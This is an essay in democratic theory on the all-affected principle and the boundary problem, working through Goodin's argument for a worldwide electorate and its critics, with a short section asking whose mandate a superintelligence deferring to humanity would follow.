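# The all-affected principle, the global demos and a single superintelligence

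## The all-affected principle and the problem of choosing the voters

The all-affected principle is the view in democratic theory that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in making it. Political theorists offer it as an answer to the boundary problem, the question of who should belong to the demos, meaning the set of people entitled to take part in a decision. The question matters because even a carefully counted vote is not very democratic if the wrong people are voting. Most writing about democracy, however, takes the demos as given, usually as the citizens of a state, and asks how its members should vote or choose representatives.

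### Why a vote cannot choose its own voters

Northern Ireland is a standard example of the problem. An old-style Unionist wants the voters of the United Kingdom, or perhaps only those of Northern Ireland, to decide on any settlement. An Irish nationalist regards those boundaries as a kind of international gerrymandering. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius notes in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* that both can be dedicated democrats who want a fair referendum. They disagree about who should vote in it. Voters in Northern Ireland and in the Republic of Ireland each held a ballot on the Good Friday Agreement, while only their government represented the people of Great Britain. The same problem arises in smaller disputes. When Stockholm held a referendum on congestion charges, only residents of the city could vote, and many people thought that suburban commuters, who would be paying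 the charge, should have had a vote too.

Holding a vote on who may vote leads to a regress, because that vote also needs an electorate, and choosing that electorate raises the same question again. This regress is central to the boundary problem. A group can't settle the question by voting that it is the right electorate, because another group's vote, just as properly conducted, could contradict it. For example, a majority in the United Kingdom might well endorse a United Kingdom electorate, while a majority on the island of Ireland might endorse an all-Ireland one.

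Frederick Whelan, the American political scientist who named the boundary problem in 1983, concluded that because democracy is a method by which a group governs itself, it presupposes the group and cannot settle who is in it. He thought that admitting this might moderate some of the larger claims people make for democracy, such as that it is the only foundation of legitimate government. The democratic theorist Robert Dahl had complained in 1970 that the great political philosophers almost totally neglected the question of who makes up "the people". By 1989 Dahl had come to a view close to Whelan's, that democratic ideas alone yield no definite answer.

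Arrhenius thinks they both gave up too early, and the reason matters for everything that follows. Democracy can be a decision method, a practical procedure for getting things settled. It can also be a normative ideal, a standard for how power ought to be shared, against which people judge procedures. The regress defeats only the hope that the method could supply its own electorate. It leaves open whether an argument from the ideal could do so. (Utilitarians are in a similar position. They can hold that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being while advising everyone to follow simple rules, because nobody can do the sums each time.)

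Existing borders seem a poor way to decide who should ideally get a vote. Arrhenius imagines an American government that plans an atmospheric nuclear test and lets its citizens choose the site by referendum. A test over Nevada would harm only Americans, while fallout from a test near the southern border would blow into Mexico and harm only Mexicans. The Americans vote for the border. Most readers will think this vote was democratically flawed, which it would not be if the right demos were simply the population of the state making the decision. The natural explanation is that the vote excluded the people the test would harm.

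### "What touches all must be approved by all"

The intuition has a slogan much older than the modern debate. In 531 the emperor Justinian ruled on a narrow point of Roman private law. Lawyers had doubted whether one guardian could act alone for a minor who had several. Justinian ruled that one guardian's consent was normally enough, unless the guardians had divided the administration between them. But he thought it would be absurd to abolish a man's office without his consent, and perhaps without his knowledge. All the guardians therefore had to agree to end the guardianship, so that what touched them all should have the approval of all.

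Medieval lawyers took the phrase from Roman guardianship law and made it a maxim of public life, *quod omnes tangit*. They used it to justify the power of representatives in early parliaments to bind the people who had sent them. A contributor to Liberty Fund's *Magna Carta* (2015) concedes that a cynic would find this extension too far-fetched to take seriously, but defends it on the grounds that the lawyers saw in the guardianship rule a principle of due process, which could reasonably govern cases that had never come up in Rome. That is fair, but this history supports the all-affected principle less than people sometimes suggest, because neither version gave a vote to every person a decision might affect. In the original law, "all" meant a handful of office-holders, each with what amounted to a veto, while in the medieval maxim it meant people who gave their approval through representatives.

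That idea is recent. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, report that many scholars trace the current use of the principle to Dahl, who held in 1970 that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. Dahl called this very likely the best general principle of inclusion that anyone would find, and saw it behind slogans such as "no taxation without representation", but he soon began listing its problems. Three people in one city might have the same stake in its schools but quite different stakes in its zoning rules, which raises the question of whether all three should vote on schools but only some of them on zoning. He also asked whether people who pay more tax should get more votes on taxes if they have a larger stake in the decision. A friend in Latin America remarked to him, half seriously, that his people ought to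 vote in American elections because the results had such large consequences for his country, and Dahl thought there might be some wisdom in that.

Whelan raised a similar practical worry, that the principle seems to require a different electorate for every decision. Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, grants that this is unworkable as an everyday procedure. He denies that it counts against the principle as an ideal, since people can use a standard to compare imperfect institutions without fully meeting it. The reply works, but anyone who accepts it can no longer derive an electoral roll directly from the principle and must separately say which real arrangement comes closest.

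### Affected or bound

The main rival to the all-affected principle is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to the people whom a decision binds or coerces. Suppose a coastal state cuts the amount of cod that its own boats may land. The law binds the domestic fishermen, who face fines if they ignore it. It does not bind foreign crews who fish the same stock on their own side of the maritime border, though it changes their catch, quite possibly for the better. The all-subjected principle gives a claim to a say in the quota only to the domestic fishermen and anyone else under the state's law, whereas the all-affected principle also gives one to the foreign crews.

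Sweden built the Barsebäck nuclear plant on its south coast, across the water from Copenhagen, all of which lies within 40 kilometres of the plant. The Swedish parliament controlled the choice of site, the maintenance rules and the decision to close the plant. Arrhenius argues that Danes would have borne most of the burden of a serious accident. Swedish law on nuclear maintenance did not bind them, and they had hardly any influence over it.

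The all-subjected principle rests on an old line of thought, which Fung and Gray trace to Locke and Rousseau. On this view, a state commands people and forces them to comply, and this special kind of power needs a special justification to the people subject to it, which their political rights help to provide. Merely affecting someone, as a neighbour does by selling up or a rival firm does by cutting prices, does not involve this kind of power. Supporters also expect the principle to keep electorates close to their present size.

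It is not clear that the all-subjected principle, which gives a vote to everyone bound by a law, would yield a smaller electorate. Arrhenius points out that a Swedish seat-belt law binds him even if he never travels by car, because he would be liable to prosecution if he did so without a belt. In the same way, South African law binds everyone on earth, since anyone who went there and broke it would be liable. A defender can tighten the definition, for instance by requiring that the state's officials can actually reach the person, but must then justify the new definition. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, tried to give the principle its most credible form and still found serious difficulties. They suggest treating it as part of the all-affected principle, with being bound by law as one way of being affected. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle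 in Democratic Theory and Practice*, objects that the all-subjected principle sets clear boundaries only by ignoring harms that cross borders when laws do not. These objections do not refute the underlying idea that people coerced by a law should have a say in it, since the fault may lie in how the principle defines being bound.

### What the plain version leaves open

The one-sentence form of the all-affected principle is easy to accept, partly because it is so vague. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby (2020) insist that any comprehensive version has to specify which interests count, and whether a decision must actually, probably or only possibly affect them. A full version also has to specify how large the effect must be and what having a "say" means.

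Interests come first because counting too many kinds of them produces odd results. I may be so disgusted by what my neighbour reads, or by what goes on in his bedroom, that my well-being suffers. Arrhenius uses such "nosy preferences" to argue that an effect on my well-being is not enough to entitle me to a share of power over someone else's life. Warren proposes counting only interests in self-development and self-determination, roughly the chance to develop one's own life and to govern it. This excludes nosy preferences, but it depends heavily on a theory of which interests are essential, and people who disagree about that will disagree about who may vote.

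The size of an effect matters because almost everything affects almost everyone a little. Arrhenius doubts that the school curriculum in Waco, Texas, is any business of Icelanders, though it might be if the teachers there use hair spray that destroys the ozone layer. Some versions of the principle count only effects above a minimum size, and others give more power to people with more to gain or lose.

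Barsebäck also shows why it matters whether the principle counts risks or only actual effects. The serious accident never came, so if only actual effects count, the decision to build there hardly affected the people of Copenhagen, apart from worrying them. If risk counts, it clearly did affect them, and that risk was their whole complaint. The choice between these readings determines how far the demos extends. In 2007 the political philosopher Robert Goodin argued that the only coherent reading counts everyone whom any option might possibly affect, which includes nearly everyone in the world on nearly every question.

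The say that affected people should get is usually assumed to be a vote, but it could take other forms. Fung and Gray mention the right to speak before a council, representation by a trade union, protest, and a legal duty on decision-makers to review how their plans will affect outsiders. A weaker say is easier to extend to many people. Plenty of people who would never give Danes a vote in Swedish elections would agree that Sweden should have consulted Copenhagen. Writers also disagree somewhat about whose decisions the principle covers. Dahl wrote about governments, while most of the contributors to the volume that Fung and Gray introduce extend the principle to companies, charities and even private individuals. Fung and Gray open with the example of Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulfur into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Some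 regions get milder weather and others get worse storms, though no government made the decision.

### Deferring to humanity

The billionaire's position is close to one that some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) describe when they discuss superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly every task that matters for shaping the world. Such a system could affect the climate, economies or the conditions of peace in ways that no person could avoid. One response is to build it to defer to a mandate, the instructions and limits that humanity has collectively chosen, instead of following its own or its owner's view of what is best.

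A well-known early proposal of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky put forward in 2004. The system would work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, and would act where those wishes agree. Nobody votes, but the calculation has to start from somebody's wishes, and starting with different people may well change the result. Yudkowsky chose to start with humankind as a whole. That may be the right choice, but it was a premise, adopted before any wishes had been extrapolated.

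*Who Should Decide* distinguishes the question of who should make a decision from the questions of how they should make it and what the right decision would be. A superintelligence might help a great deal with the last two. It could design a better voting procedure, or work out which policy would best serve a given set of aims. But it cannot find out who should decide by deferring, because it would first need to know whom to ask, which leads back to the regress. It could reason its way to an answer, but then it would be choosing humanity's voters on its own judgment, which is a large exception for a deferential system to make.

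Leaving the voters unspecified does not avoid the problem of choosing them either. A system told to do "what people collectively choose" has to follow someone's choices, whether those of the developer's customers, the citizens of one country, or everybody. Suppose cooling the planet would benefit Americans but harm most other people. An American electorate and a worldwide one could then give the system opposite mandates, each by a clear majority in an honest count. Whoever writes the rule for deferring to people therefore decides the outcome, perhaps without noticing.

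The widest candidate is the global demos, which includes everyone in the world who can take part. (Young children, future generations and animals raise a further problem, since someone else would have to speak for them.) Goodin reached something close to this for ordinary governments, whose decisions often have only slight or doubtful effects on most of the world, and critics have raised several objections to his argument. The question is whether any of those objections still apply when a single system, deferring to humanity's collective choice, makes decisions that affect everyone. If none do, the all-affected principle leaves no defensible demos smaller than the whole world.

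## Goodin's argument that everyone possibly affected must be included

Robert Goodin's 2007 paper, *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, starts from a gap in the usual definitions of democracy. The economist Joseph Schumpeter, for instance, defined it as an arrangement in which individuals win power by competing for the people's vote. As Arrhenius points out, this leaves open who the people are. Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson (2021), in *The Problem(s) of Constituting the Demos*, quote Goodin's reason for thinking the gap serious. If democratic theory sets no rule for who belongs to the demos, then nobody can violate democratic principles by choosing its members however they like. A government could then give out votes by race, or only to members of the ruling party, and its elections would be as democratic as any others. According to a blog's 2021 notes on Goodin's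 paper, most scholars reject a view on which Rhodesia or the Soviet Union might count as a democracy.

Goodin therefore wants a principle that picks out the right voters, even if the principle was never itself put to a vote. Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson imagine a monarch who, just before giving up power, makes a rule that guarantees everyone a fair and equal say. Nobody voted for the rule, and the people might even have voted it down, but the decisions they then make under it are still democratic. A theory of the demos has to give a reason for including these people and not others, and Goodin looks for that reason in what makes it worthwhile for people to decide things together at all.

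Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, reconstructs the middle and end of Goodin's argument, and the blog's notes cover the beginning. Put together, the two accounts give six steps:

1. Territory, history and nationality matter for membership of a demos only as rough signs that people's interests are interlinked.
2. The demos should therefore consist of the people whose interests a decision affects.
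3. Which people a decision actually affects depends on what the voters decide, and that depends on who the voters are.
4. The demos must therefore include everyone whom any option on the agenda could affect, compared with the status quo.
5. Setting the agenda is itself a decision, so the demos must include everyone whom any option on any possible agenda could affect.
6. That is virtually everyone in the world.

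Even for a small decision, the group of people who must be included grows quickly. Suppose a town with 1,000 voters has a million dollars to spend, and everyone in the town has a stake in how the council spends it.

### From neighbours to affected interests

Premise 1 is a claim about why the townspeople look like the obvious electorate. Goodin returned to the point in a later chapter, *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024), arguing that living close together tends to make people's dealings with one another more frequent, more wide-ranging, deeper and more certain. But people may see their next-door neighbours every day without the relationship becoming deep, and have much closer dealings with grown children who live abroad. Where people's dealings do have these features, they can usually do better by making some decisions jointly, and common rules save them from bargaining afresh over every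 dispute. Distance itself has no moral importance. A family living a hundred metres outside the town boundary, with children at the town's school, seems to have as good a claim to a say in how the school is run as a family just inside it.

Lagerspetz argues that people's interests are largely the product of political institutions, so it is misleading to take the interests as given and then ask where the boundaries should go. The townspeople may share an interest in the school only because the town built one. He adds that citizens have an interest in whatever their government does in their name, even when a law affects only drafted soldiers or a minority to which they don't belong. This interest comes with membership, so membership can't be merely a sign of it. His objection shows that premise 1 is too simple. But an interest that people acquire by becoming members can't be used to decide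 who should be a member, which was the problem Goodin set out to solve.

Premise 2 follows fairly naturally from premise 1. If interlinked interests are what make a group the right one to decide, then the vote should extend as far as the interests do. Suppose one use for the million dollars is a flood wall, which would keep the town dry by sending more water into a village downstream. The villagers have no share in the town's history and pay none of its taxes, but they have a great deal at stake in the wall. (Some theorists deny that this earns them a vote, as opposed to compensation or a hearing.)

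### A roll that depends on the result

A numerical example illustrates the next premise. Suppose the council offers two options, the flood wall and a swimming pool that would not affect anyone outside the town. In the town, 520 voters want the wall and 480 want the pool. The village has 100 voters, all of whom would vote for the pool in order to stop the wall.

On the actual reading of the all-affected principle, only the people affected by the option chosen should have a vote. If the town votes alone, the wall wins by 520 to 480. But the wall floods the village, so the villagers should have had a vote. With the villagers included, the pool wins by 580 to 520. But the pool does not affect the village, so the villagers should not have had a vote, and without them the wall wins again. Whichever list of voters the council uses, the option chosen makes that list wrong.

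Most decisions are less awkward than this. If the townspeople had voted for the pool by a wide margin, nobody in the village would have been affected, and the list of voters would have been correct. But the council couldn't have known that before the count, when it needed the list. Goodin concluded that the actual reading is incoherent. Owen (2012), in *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos*, defends the reading against what he calls Goodin's "incoherence argument".

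Lagerspetz, who sides with Goodin here, uses a simpler case. Accepting a project would change only A's situation, and the alternative would change only B's. On the actual reading, A alone was entitled to decide if the project goes ahead, and B alone if it doesn't. Most people would say that both had a stake. Lagerspetz attributes the problem to the ordinary idea of a cause, on which things that don't happen are not usually links in a causal chain. When the council rejects the pool, nothing happens to the children who would have swum in it, yet it seems odd to say that the decision did not affect their interests.

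### Measuring effects from the status quo

Goodin's solution is to draw up the list of voters from the options, regardless of which one wins. This is the possible reading, and in its first form it includes everyone whom at least one option on the agenda would affect. The wall is on the agenda, so the villagers get a vote. There are now 1,100 voters, and the pool wins by 580 to 520. The village stays dry, but the villagers were still entitled to vote. Suppose the council adds a third option, a bypass that would send lorries past a hamlet with 60 voters. The electorate then rises to 1,160, even if nobody votes for the bypass.

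An option affects someone only relative to an alternative, and according to the blog's notes, Goodin compares each option with the status quo. For any option *x*, let A(*x*) be the set of people whose position under *x* would differ from their position now. Under the actual reading, the people in A(*w*) get the vote, where *w* is the winning option, but nobody can identify *w* until somebody has voted. Under the possible reading, everyone in A(*x*) for at least one *x* on the agenda gets the vote. Anyone with good enough forecasts could identify these people in advance.

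The choice of baseline makes no difference if keeping the status quo is one of the options. A person then counts whenever any two options would leave them in different positions, and any other option would serve equally well as the baseline. The choice matters when the status quo is not an option. Suppose every option before a council would close the same car park, which traders from outside the town use on market days. The traders would lose the same amount whichever option won. They are affected compared with the status quo, so they get a vote, but they would not count if the council compared the options only with one another.

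The status quo seems the better baseline here, because the traders are about to lose something. But their vote does little for them, because they can only choose between the wall, the pool and the bypass, which they may not care about, and can't save the car park. To protect their interests, they would need a say in what goes on the list.

### The agenda step

Whoever writes the list of options can often settle the outcome. The council could drop the pool and offer two designs for the wall, both of which would flood the village. All the villagers could vote, as step 4 requires, but their votes couldn't prevent the flood. A demos that includes everyone affected by the listed options can therefore still be unfair if the list is unfair.

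Goodin responds by treating the writing of the list as another decision and applying the principle to it. This brings back the circle from premise 3, because who is affected by the choice of an agenda depends on which agenda is chosen, and that depends on who chooses. The council can escape the circle as before, by including everyone whom any option on any possible agenda could affect.

The council does not have to spend its million dollars in the town. Lagerspetz points out that any resource used for one purpose, whether a dollar or an hour of someone's time, could be used for another. The council could pay for a clinic in Malawi, or for new roofs on a row of houses in Peru. For almost anyone on earth, there is some way of spending the money that would affect them, and on the possible reading that is enough to give them a vote.

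Steps 2 to 4 raised the electorate from 1,000 to 1,160, and the agenda step raises it to several billion. The earlier steps added groups because of particular options somebody had proposed, the villagers because of the wall and the hamlet because of the bypass. The agenda step doesn't require anyone to propose an option, so the only remaining limit is what the money could conceivably do. The electorate for spending one dollar is about as large as the electorate for spending a million, because even one dollar could go to anyone in the world.

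The argument requires only that each person could be affected by some option, not that any single option would affect everyone. No single way of spending the town's million dollars could do that. A decision about whether to cool the planet is different, because one option already under consideration would change the weather for nearly everyone. By step 4, the demos for that decision is therefore worldwide, and someone who rejects the agenda step as far-fetched would still have to accept this.

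Lagerspetz thinks it clear that only harms can give people a right to take part. Counting only harms would still not shrink the circle by itself. Patients in Malawi who never get their clinic are no worse off than before, so the missed benefit would no longer give them a vote. But the council could also spend its million dollars on hiring people to ruin the reputation of nearly anyone, and nothing in step 5 keeps such a proposal off the list of possible agendas. Shrinking the circle would take a rule that excludes options nobody will seriously propose, such as counting only the people whom a decision would probably affect.

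The argument is weaker where it moves from voting on the agenda to voting on the options. In a line that Lagerspetz quotes, Goodin extends the worldwide vote to "any proposal or any proposal for proposals". The agenda step supports a worldwide vote on proposals for proposals. But suppose the whole world has voted to narrow the agenda to the wall or the pool. A farmer in Peru now has nothing at stake in the choice between them, and by the reasoning of step 4 only the town and the village should vote on it. Goodin could reply that the agenda is never closed while somebody may still propose sending the money elsewhere. He also thought that extra voters with no interest in a question do no harm. Even without those replies, the town and the village would be choosing only between options the whole world had selected, so the global demos would hold the larger power.

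### Accepting the conclusion as an ideal

Goodin concludes that if the all-affected principle is the best basis for constituting the demos, and the possible reading is the best version of it, then at least in principle we should give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually ..." (quoted in Lagerspetz). Lagerspetz remarks that many people would regard such a result as a *reductio ad absurdum*, a proof that one of the premises must be false. Goodin believed both premises and so accepted the result. The logic of the argument doesn't favour either response, since it establishes only that the two premises together are incompatible with a small demos.

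The conclusion is slightly less radical than it sounds, because it covers only matters that people ought to settle by voting. According to the blog's notes, the 2007 paper recognises that democracy has to respect privacy, and that people's personal lives and the internal running of businesses can't be put to a vote of everyone they might affect. In the 2024 chapter, Goodin distinguishes more sharply between principles that determine who votes on a matter, such as the all-affected principle, and principles that determine whether anyone should vote on it at all. For example, the fact that a marriage may affect the neighbours doesn't by itself entitle them to vote on it.

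Goodin also conceded that a worldwide vote on everything is not feasible. He said that people should look for the feasible arrangements that come closest to it, and suggested a role for international law. Like Arrhenius, he was treating the principle as an ideal. The people left out of a decision about a swimming pool could therefore still have a claim to be included, even though nobody will ever hold a global ballot about it.

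Goodin's later position is more moderate. *Proximity Principle, Adieu* proposes a higher tier of government with limited powers, in which everyone affected by a state's actions beyond its borders would have a vote, while local voters would still decide purely local matters. Goodin bases the local tier on a separate principle of decentralisation, so it need not conflict with his earlier argument. But the agenda step leaves it unclear which matters could be purely local. In one example, Goodin imagines a closed country, rather like Japan just before Commodore Perry's arrival, where nothing the authorities do affects anyone abroad, and says that the all-affected principle would give no foreigner a vote there. That seems right if mountains or oceans cut the country off. But Goodin allows that the isolation could be a deliberate policy. In that case ending it was always a possible item on the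 agenda, and by his 2007 reasoning the foreign merchants whom the policy kept out should have had a vote. The later chapter also treats the effect of a state's laws on distant people as an empirical question, whereas the agenda step gave almost everyone a vote without any empirical inquiry.

### Whether the principle can still draw boundaries

Lagerspetz agrees with Goodin that the only coherent version of the principle includes everyone possibly affected, but thinks this ruins the principle. In his view, people were attracted to it mainly because they wanted a reasoned way to draw boundaries between sets of voters, which standard theories of democracy had failed to provide. If everyone possibly affected must be included, then ideally no boundaries are justifiable. Any workable arrangement still needs some, and Lagerspetz concludes that we are "back in square one" because the principle can't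 help draw them.

Goodin's appeal to the closest feasible arrangement is supposed to prevent this, but Lagerspetz replies that closeness needs a measure, so he rejects Arrhenius's comparison with utilitarianism. Utilitarianism has one supreme aim and treats well-being as a quantity, so in theory a utilitarian can rank any two imperfect rules. The all-affected principle, however, is only one of several democratic requirements. One arrangement might include more of the people affected, another might give them more real influence, and a third might exclude more of the people who are not affected. The first could then be closer to the ideal than the second in one respect, the second closer than the third in another, and the third closer than the first in yet another. This resembles Condorcet's paradox, in which majority preferences among three options form a cycle.

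A larger electorate is also not always a better approximation. Lagerspetz imagines a decision that affects everyone in a group F. F contains a smaller group G, such as the citizens of a state, and G contains a local community H. If it is impractical for F to decide, it does not follow that G should decide rather than H, because the reasons against letting F decide may also apply to G.

If the village downstream of the town's flood wall lies across a national border, handing the decision to the town's whole country might add 50 million voters but no villagers. An electorate of just the town and the village, 1,100 people in all, looks much better because the villagers have a lot to lose from something the council is seriously considering. But the possible reading gave votes to several billion people because it ignored how much each of them had to lose and how likely that loss was. Anyone who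 wants to justify the electorate of 1,100 as an approximation has to bring those considerations back in, and they alone then determine the boundary. This seems to me the most damaging version of Lagerspetz's charge.

The charge does not show that Goodin's conclusion is false. "Everyone" is a definite answer to who belongs to the demos, even if it may not help someone drawing up a voting register. The charge also depends on the ideal being out of reach. If people could hold a worldwide vote on some question, they would not need a second-best electorate for it, and the problem of measuring closeness would not arise. Lagerspetz would grant this only for a handful of questions. He points out that even the most ardent cosmopolitans would not want a world government to decide every issue, so most decisions would still need boundaries.

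Goodin takes his argument to shift the burden of proof. People who still hope to draw boundaries with the all-affected principle must either show that his conclusion does not follow from the standard version, or find a different version that keeps its original appeal. A good place to start on the first option is premise 3, because if the actual reading is coherent, there is no need to move from actual to possible effects.

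## Whether counting only the actually affected is incoherent

Goodin objects that the actual reading is circular, because who is affected depends on the outcome and the outcome depends on who has a say. Gillerke (2022), in *Voice and Vote*, agrees with Goodin that this makes the reading incoherent. But two things can depend on each other without contradiction. The price of wheat depends on how much farmers plant, and how much they plant depends on the price, yet wheat has a price. To show that the actual reading is incoherent, Goodin needs cases in which no possible electorate matches the set of people its decision would affect.

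### The circle written out

Let *S* be a set of voters and D(*S*) the option those voters would choose. As before, A(*x*) is the set of people whose position under option *x* would differ from their position now. The actual reading then requires that

*S* = A(D(*S*)).

In words, the voters must be exactly the people affected by what they decide. This notation is a reconstruction, not Goodin's own. It assumes that people's preferences stay the same whoever else is voting, and that some rule breaks ties. Both assumptions help the actual reading. It also helps to suppose that somebody knows all the preferences in advance, since this removes the practical difficulty that a council can't foresee the result of its own vote.

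Any solution has to be one of the sets A(*x*), since nothing else can appear on the right-hand side. That makes the test simple. Take the people whom an option would affect, let them vote alone, and see whether they choose that option. In the case of the flood wall and the pool, neither the town alone nor the town and the village together pass, though the town would if it preferred the pool by a wide margin. (If every option would affect everyone, an electorate of everyone passes automatically.)

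This circle is different from the regress about voting on who may vote. Arrhenius stops the regress by arguing that we can find out who is affected by studying the consequences of each policy with a theory of which effects matter. He notes that no utilitarian has suggested using the utilitarian principle to settle what well-being is. But his reply doesn't break the circle, because the equation above doesn't depend on an earlier vote. Even a perfectly informed and impartial registrar with full authority to draw up the roll would still have to find an *S* that satisfies the equation.

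### A dump and a well

Suppose a county has to put a waste dump in one of two villages, each with a single voter, Ada in one and Ben in the other. The dump affects only the village that gets it, and each of them would vote to send it to the other. The next year the county has money for one well, which would help only the village that gets it, and each would vote for their own.

| Who votes | Dump goes to | Dump affects | Well goes to | Well affects |
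|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada alone | Ben's village | Ben | Ada's village | Ada |
| Ben alone | Ada's village | Ada | Ben's village | Ben |
| Both | either, after a tie | only one of them | either, after a tie | only one of them |

No electorate for the dump decision consists of exactly the people it affects. If Ada votes alone, she sends the dump to Ben, who should then have been the only voter. If Ben votes alone, he sends it to Ada, and she should have been. If both vote, they tie, and however the county breaks the tie, only one of them gets the dump, so the other should not have voted.

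In the well case, two electorates satisfy the principle. If Ada votes alone, she gives herself the well, which affects only her, so she was rightly the only voter. The same is true of Ben. Decisions about burdens will tend to resemble the dump case, because people rarely choose an option that would harm them, and decisions about benefits will tend to resemble the well case.

A principle for choosing electorates should be able to handle a decision as ordinary as where a county puts its dump. A defender could reply that many sound principles are sometimes impossible to obey, as when someone has made two promises and can keep only one. But that person created the conflict by making both promises, whereas the county has only tried to find a site for its waste.

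The well is arguably the worse case. Here the county can obey the principle, but only by letting one village make the decision and keep all the water. Ada's exclusion of Ben justifies itself, because he got nothing and so the decision did not affect him. People adopted the all-affected principle largely to protect outsiders, yet on the actual reading a group could satisfy it by excluding outsiders and keeping everything. Better forecasting wouldn't help, because a registrar who knew every vote in advance would still have two consistent rolls and no reason to prefer one to the other.

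Lagerspetz states the principle with an "if and only if", so it excludes the unaffected as well as including the affected. The requirement can be softened by dropping the exclusion, so that the electorate must contain everyone affected but may contain other people too. Then Ada and Ben can vote together on the dump, even though one of them will turn out to be spared. An electorate of this kind always exists, because if everyone whom any listed option would affect votes together, the group can't choose an option that affects somebody outside it. Goodin saw no harm in extra voters, so he would have little reason to object to the change. But it doesn't resolve the case of the well, because Ada can still vote alone and leave out nobody whom her choice affects.

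"Incoherent" is therefore a slightly loose word for the problem. The actual reading gives one answer, none or several, depending on the case, and some of its answers are bad. The fault seems to lie in A(*x*), which leaves out Ben when he loses the well and Ada when she escapes the dump. Both had as much at stake in the decision as the person who ended up on the roll.

### Counting the option not taken

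Decisions to do nothing show why A(*x*) is too narrow. Gillerke prefers the term "actually affected" to "causally affected" because a government that decides not to interfere in the housing market does not actively cause any change in rents, yet its decision still matters to people.

In Gillerke's example, a decision not to build social housing affects people on low incomes, while a decision to build it may affect those who profit from high rents. Gillerke takes this as an instance of the circle, since the people affected vary with the decision. But the example can also be read as a choice that affects both groups whichever way it goes. If a decision not to build affects poor tenants because they lose homes they could have had, then a decision to build affects them too, because they get those homes. The landlords' rents also depend on the choice in both cases.

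Lagerspetz reaches the same conclusion about his case of A and B, which has the same structure as the dump and the well: each of the two options would change only one person's situation. He moves from this case to the possible reading and its worldwide electorate, but the case supports only the much narrower claim that A and B count because they would fare differently under the two options somebody is actually choosing between. It doesn't cover options that might have been on the list but were not.

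Arrhenius develops this narrower idea in reply to the political philosopher David Miller, who made a version of the circularity charge in 2009. In Miller's example, group X must choose between two policies, one of which would harm group Y while the other would not. Miller argues that we can't know whether Y should vote until we know which policy will win. Arrhenius assigns numbers to the example, so that policy 1 gives X a value of 10 and Y a value of −10, while policy 2 gives X 5 and Y 0. Miller compares each outcome with how things stood before, so Y counts as affected only if policy 1 wins. Arrhenius compares the two policies with each other. The choice makes a difference of 10 to Y whichever policy wins, so Y belongs in the electorate. On his account, the set of people affected varies "only with the choice situation".

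A measure that fits this account comes from Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, who suggests, a little tentatively, that a person's stake is the largest difference in value for that person between the possible outcomes of a decision. Let C be the choice set, the options among which people are deciding, and let *v*(*x*) be the value of option *x* to a given person. Then

stake = the highest *v*(*x*) in C − the lowest *v*(*x*) in C,

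and the electorate is everyone whose stake is greater than zero. In Miller's example X's stake is 5 and Y's is 10. D(*S*) does not appear anywhere in this definition, so the circle has gone. Ada and Ben both get a vote on the dump, and both get a vote on the well. With one vote each they will still tie, of course, because the definition settles only who takes part.

The comparison works only for people who would exist under each of the options. Tännsjö argues that major political decisions change who meets whom and when children are conceived, so that after a few generations the people alive would not have existed if the decision had gone differently. He concludes that, on an ordinary understanding of "affected", the decision did not affect them. This may be a serious limitation for a theory of what we owe to posterity, but it doesn't matter for drawing up an electoral roll, because anyone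 able to vote already exists.

Another worry is that counting stakes in this way gives people a say over too much. How you vote is itself a choice in which others may have a lot at stake, so perhaps they should vote on it, and you should vote on how they cast those votes, and so on. Arrhenius replies partly that control over one's own vote is a basic interest, like freedom of speech. He also considers three people who must choose between A, which gives one unit to each of the first two, and B, which gives one unit to the third. A vote on how the first person should vote could still end only in A or B, with the same stakes for the same three people. It would therefore call for the same distribution of influence as the original vote, and so would any further vote in the regress.

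### An actual reading or a modest possible one

In *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos*, David Owen defends an "all actually affected" formulation against Goodin, then considers how to specify the choice set that goes with the principle. Anyone who defends the actual reading by pointing to the options not taken must address this question, because people's stakes then depend on what those options were. Owen concludes that being affected grounds a duty of justification rather than a vote.

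There is a good case for keeping the word "actually". A defendant whom the jury acquits may go home no worse off than before the trial, but few would deny that the verdict affected her. Her liberty actually depended on it. Similarly, Ada actually had something at stake in where the dump went, though the harm to her was only possible.

The repaired reading, though, is no longer the one that Goodin attacked. It gives people votes because of options that may well lose, which was the distinctive feature of the possible reading. Goodin had used the same idea himself in a passage that Gillerke quotes, where he says that a person is affected not only by what the voters decide but "by the range of alternative courses of action from which that course was chosen". If keeping the status quo is one of the options, the repaired reading picks out exactly the same people as step 4 of Goodin's argument.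 Arrhenius presents his view as a third alternative, which avoids both circularity and a universal electorate. It does avoid both, but it does so as a version of the possible reading, limited to the options in the choice set.

The repaired reading and step 4 can give different answers when keeping the status quo is not an option. The market traders who would lose their car park under every option have a stake of zero by Tännsjö's measure, but Goodin's comparison with the present gives them a vote. Goodin's version looks safer, because whoever sets the options can easily leave people with a zero stake. If the county wanted to keep a third village out of the vote on the dump, it could route the lorries through that village under both plans. The villagers would then have no stake in the choice between the plans, although both would make their lives worse.

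Premise 3 therefore stands as a claim about the original form of the actual reading. Anyone persuaded by the dump and well examples should also accept something close to premise 4. But these steps add only the people affected by listed options, who number two in the county's case and 1,100 in the town's if the only options listed are the wall and the pool. The failure of the actual reading gives no reason to enfranchise the rest of the world, so Goodin's worldwide electorate depends on the agenda step.

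### Where the choice set comes from

Suppose the county owns ten possible sites for the dump, each next to a different village, and an official cuts the list to two before anybody votes. People near the other eight sites have nothing at stake in the final vote, so it seems reasonable to leave them out of it, but they had a lot at stake when the official cut the list. So did Ada and Ben, who would much rather their villages had been two of ten candidates than the only two.

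The repaired reading can deal with this by treating the lists as options. For each list, we can work out who would vote on it, what they would choose, and how each person would fare. The choice of list affects everyone who would fare better under some lists than under others, which here presumably means all ten villages. Each list fixes its own electorate before anyone votes, so the calculation isn't circular.

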